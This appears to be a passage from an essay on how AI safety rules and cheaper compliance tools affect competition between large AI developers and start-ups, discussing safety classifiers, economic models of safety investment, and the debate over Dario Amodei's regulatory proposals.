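Large developers do publish useful methods. Cunningham and colleagues presented their work, including the probe's formula and training method, at a major research conference. Researchers working on Google's Gemini published similar work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a specialised AI chip, OpenAI has also described how it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which traffic a slower reasoning model should examine. These publications don't show how much the companies keep secret.

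Publishing a method also doesn't give firms a working product. Anthropic made its main external classifier by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, so a small firm would have to build its own from an open model. The probe is mathematically simple, and one competent engineer could probably program it, but they would still need examples of dangerous conversations to train it on, a sensible threshold for blocking, and people to test it by attacking it. The firm would have to train a new probe whenever it changed its model. A start-up with no machine-learning staff gains more from a supplier that has already done this work than from the paper.

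Large developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* presents a theoretical model in which an established developer chooses how open to be, knowing that openness helps a possible rival. If entry costs are moderate, the developer can be just secretive enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge customers a monopoly price, but secrecy can't keep the rival out if entry is cheap. The model is about openness in general rather than safety tools, but it suggests that lower compliance costs, besides saving money, could make entry cheap enough that an established firm can no longer block it through secrecy.

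### When the standard rises with the savings

When the price of a test falls, a regulator may require more tests. A firm that must run *n* tests at a cost of *p* each spends *p* × *n*, so it saves money only if *n* rises by a smaller factor than *p* falls. The public may still benefit from the extra safety.

New demands could quickly use up the computing saved by Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues designed and tested these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If each further danger, such as hacking or fraud, needed a separate system that used 1% of computing, covering 23 more would bring the total back to about the original 23.7%. Using one probe for several dangers would reduce the computing needed.

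Companies also raise the standard themselves. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI now monitors its Astra model for unintended behaviour whenever it uses tools for outside customers, at what OpenAI calls a significant compute cost. OpenAI can afford this, but if regulators came to treat such monitoring as normal good practice, small companies that host models would have to pay for it too.

A firm that is exempt from a rule gains nothing when compliance becomes cheaper, and it may lose its exemption because of the lower cost. Legislators have a good reason to exempt start-ups from a test that costs $500,000, but much less reason if the cost drops to $10,000. A start-up's cost could then rise from nothing to $10,000 while Google's falls. That may be a reasonable trade-off if the test can detect a dangerous model.

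### What economic models predict

A rule can also move safety work between the developer of a general-purpose model and the start-up that builds on it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a generalist and a specialist, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of openness. The generalist first gives an AI model a safety level *s*₀, and the specialist raises it to *s*₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which they share. Their profits are

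generalist: *d* × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₀ × *s*₀²

specialist: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *s*₁ − *c*₁ × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Here *d* is the generalist's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each player. The squares make each improvement cost more than the last. The table shows the results when *d* is one half and *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are 1, except in the last row, where *c*₁ is one half.

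| Situation | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| No rule, but safety costs the specialist half as much | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. A rule that requires slightly less safety from the specialist than the market already provides makes the product less safe, because the generalist can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist also loses nearly all its profit.

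When the rule binds both players, as in the third row, both earn more than they would without it. Each was willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the rule makes that possible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

When safety becomes cheaper for one player, the other can gain more, as the last row shows. Halving the specialist's safety costs raises its own profit by a third and the generalist's by two thirds, because the specialist pays for the extra safety while both share the revenue. If safety became cheaper for the generalist instead, the specialist would gain more. Much of the benefit of a start-up's better safety tools may therefore go to the company whose model it uses.

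In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no backfiring effect in a similar model with several competing downstream firms. In Tsoy's model, safety training reduces the cost of accidents such as bad advice from a chatbot, and each firm bargains with the provider over the price of access. Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its training benefits every customer but it can't charge them for the full benefit. A minimum standard increases safety spending in this model, though a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

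The models' different results are a reason not to rely on either one to predict the effect of a particular law. Tsoy also assumes that all downstream firms have the same costs, so that model can't show whether small ones do worse. Neither model includes competition between developers of general-purpose AI models, which is the setting for the argument about frontier rules.

### Whether strict frontier rules help challengers

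In an August 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei rejected the idea that regulation must concentrate power in a few companies. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His examples were exemptions for small firms in California's bills, stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and limits on how fast the best models advance, which leave others free to catch up. He said these measures hurt frontier companies' business interests and help challengers, including open-weight developers.

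Companies below $500 million in revenue still have SB 53's basic duties if they exceed its computation threshold. Amodei overstated this detail when he wrote that the law completely exempts companies below that revenue.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives some theoretical support to the main argument. In the paper's model, an established company and a newcomer each divide their training data between making a model useful and making it safe. The established company faces more scrutiny, so it has to give more of its data to safety, and the newcomer can match its performance with less data. In one range of the results, when the established company's data grows 10,000-fold, the amount the newcomer needs grows only 1,000-fold.

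The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as its safety standard approaches the established company's. With settings based on language models, halving the difference between the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first and by about 15 when the standards are closer. The advantage also shrinks when safety and performance conflict less. Better safety methods could therefore help the established company by removing a handicap that newcomers don't have. But the model uses simple linear prediction instead of real language models, and its newcomer gains by being less safe.

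A frontier rule slows a leader mainly by delaying its releases, because the cost of compliance hardly matters to it. Suppose a challenger is 180 days behind and the government reviews only the leader's models, for 30 days each. The gap customers see would shrink to 150 days. Once the challenger reached the frontier, its own models would face the same review, so the rule would help it get closer to the leader but not overtake it.

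Among frontier companies, fixed costs again favour the largest. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. If the company paid for the team, at $1.25 million a year, the cost would be 0.25% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year and about 0.002% for Anthropic, which in August was on course to earn $65 billion a year (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation*, 2026).

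Critics think Anthropic has more to gain than Amodei admits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on how fast the best models improve could protect its lead over other frontier companies, even if it helped those further behind. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep the market power it shares with a few rivals unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt, notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so strict rules on open releases would do it little harm.

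The expense of switching suppliers could also weaken Amodei's argument. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models customers who find it expensive to leave an AI supplier, which reduces the market pressure on that supplier. A bank that has built its software around Claude won't necessarily switch just because Anthropic's next model arrives a month late. Challengers should benefit more in markets where customers can change models easily, such as routing services that already offer many models.

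Amodei is probably right that the rules he describes would burden a start-up less than they would burden Anthropic, at least until the start-up builds a frontier model. Critics have a stronger case about the companies just behind Anthropic, which would face the same duties with less money. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November outline of his proposals has so far had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

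### When the gap narrows

For firms under the same rule, the gap is the difference between their burdens:

*F*ₛ/*R*ₛ − *F*ₗ/*R*ₗ + (*v*ₛ − *v*ₗ),

where *s* marks the small firm and *l* the large one. It narrows only when the small firm saves a larger share of its revenue than the large firm does. In the invented example, with firms earning €5 million and €5 billion, it starts at 8 percentage points. Free tests that halve the fixed cost for both firms reduce it to 4 points. If instead only the large firm halves its variable cost, with software it keeps to itself, the gap grows to 9 points. Selling the same software to the small firm for €50,000 a year would leave the gap at 9, because the fee would equal the saving.

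A cheaper method is most likely to narrow the gap if it replaces work that every firm would otherwise have to do separately and can be used without hiring a specialist. A free test conducted by a public laboratory meets both conditions. Competing vendors can come close if they charge well below what the work would cost in-house. The gap is more likely to widen if the method needs expensive preparation before each use, or if regulators add duties based on what the best-equipped companies can do.

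Open-weight developers also need a safety method that works before the weights are public. A shared filter for training data does this for firms of any size, but a classifier does not. If regulators respond to cheap classifiers by requiring equally strong protection for every released model, even a large developer such as Nvidia could find it harder to publish weights.
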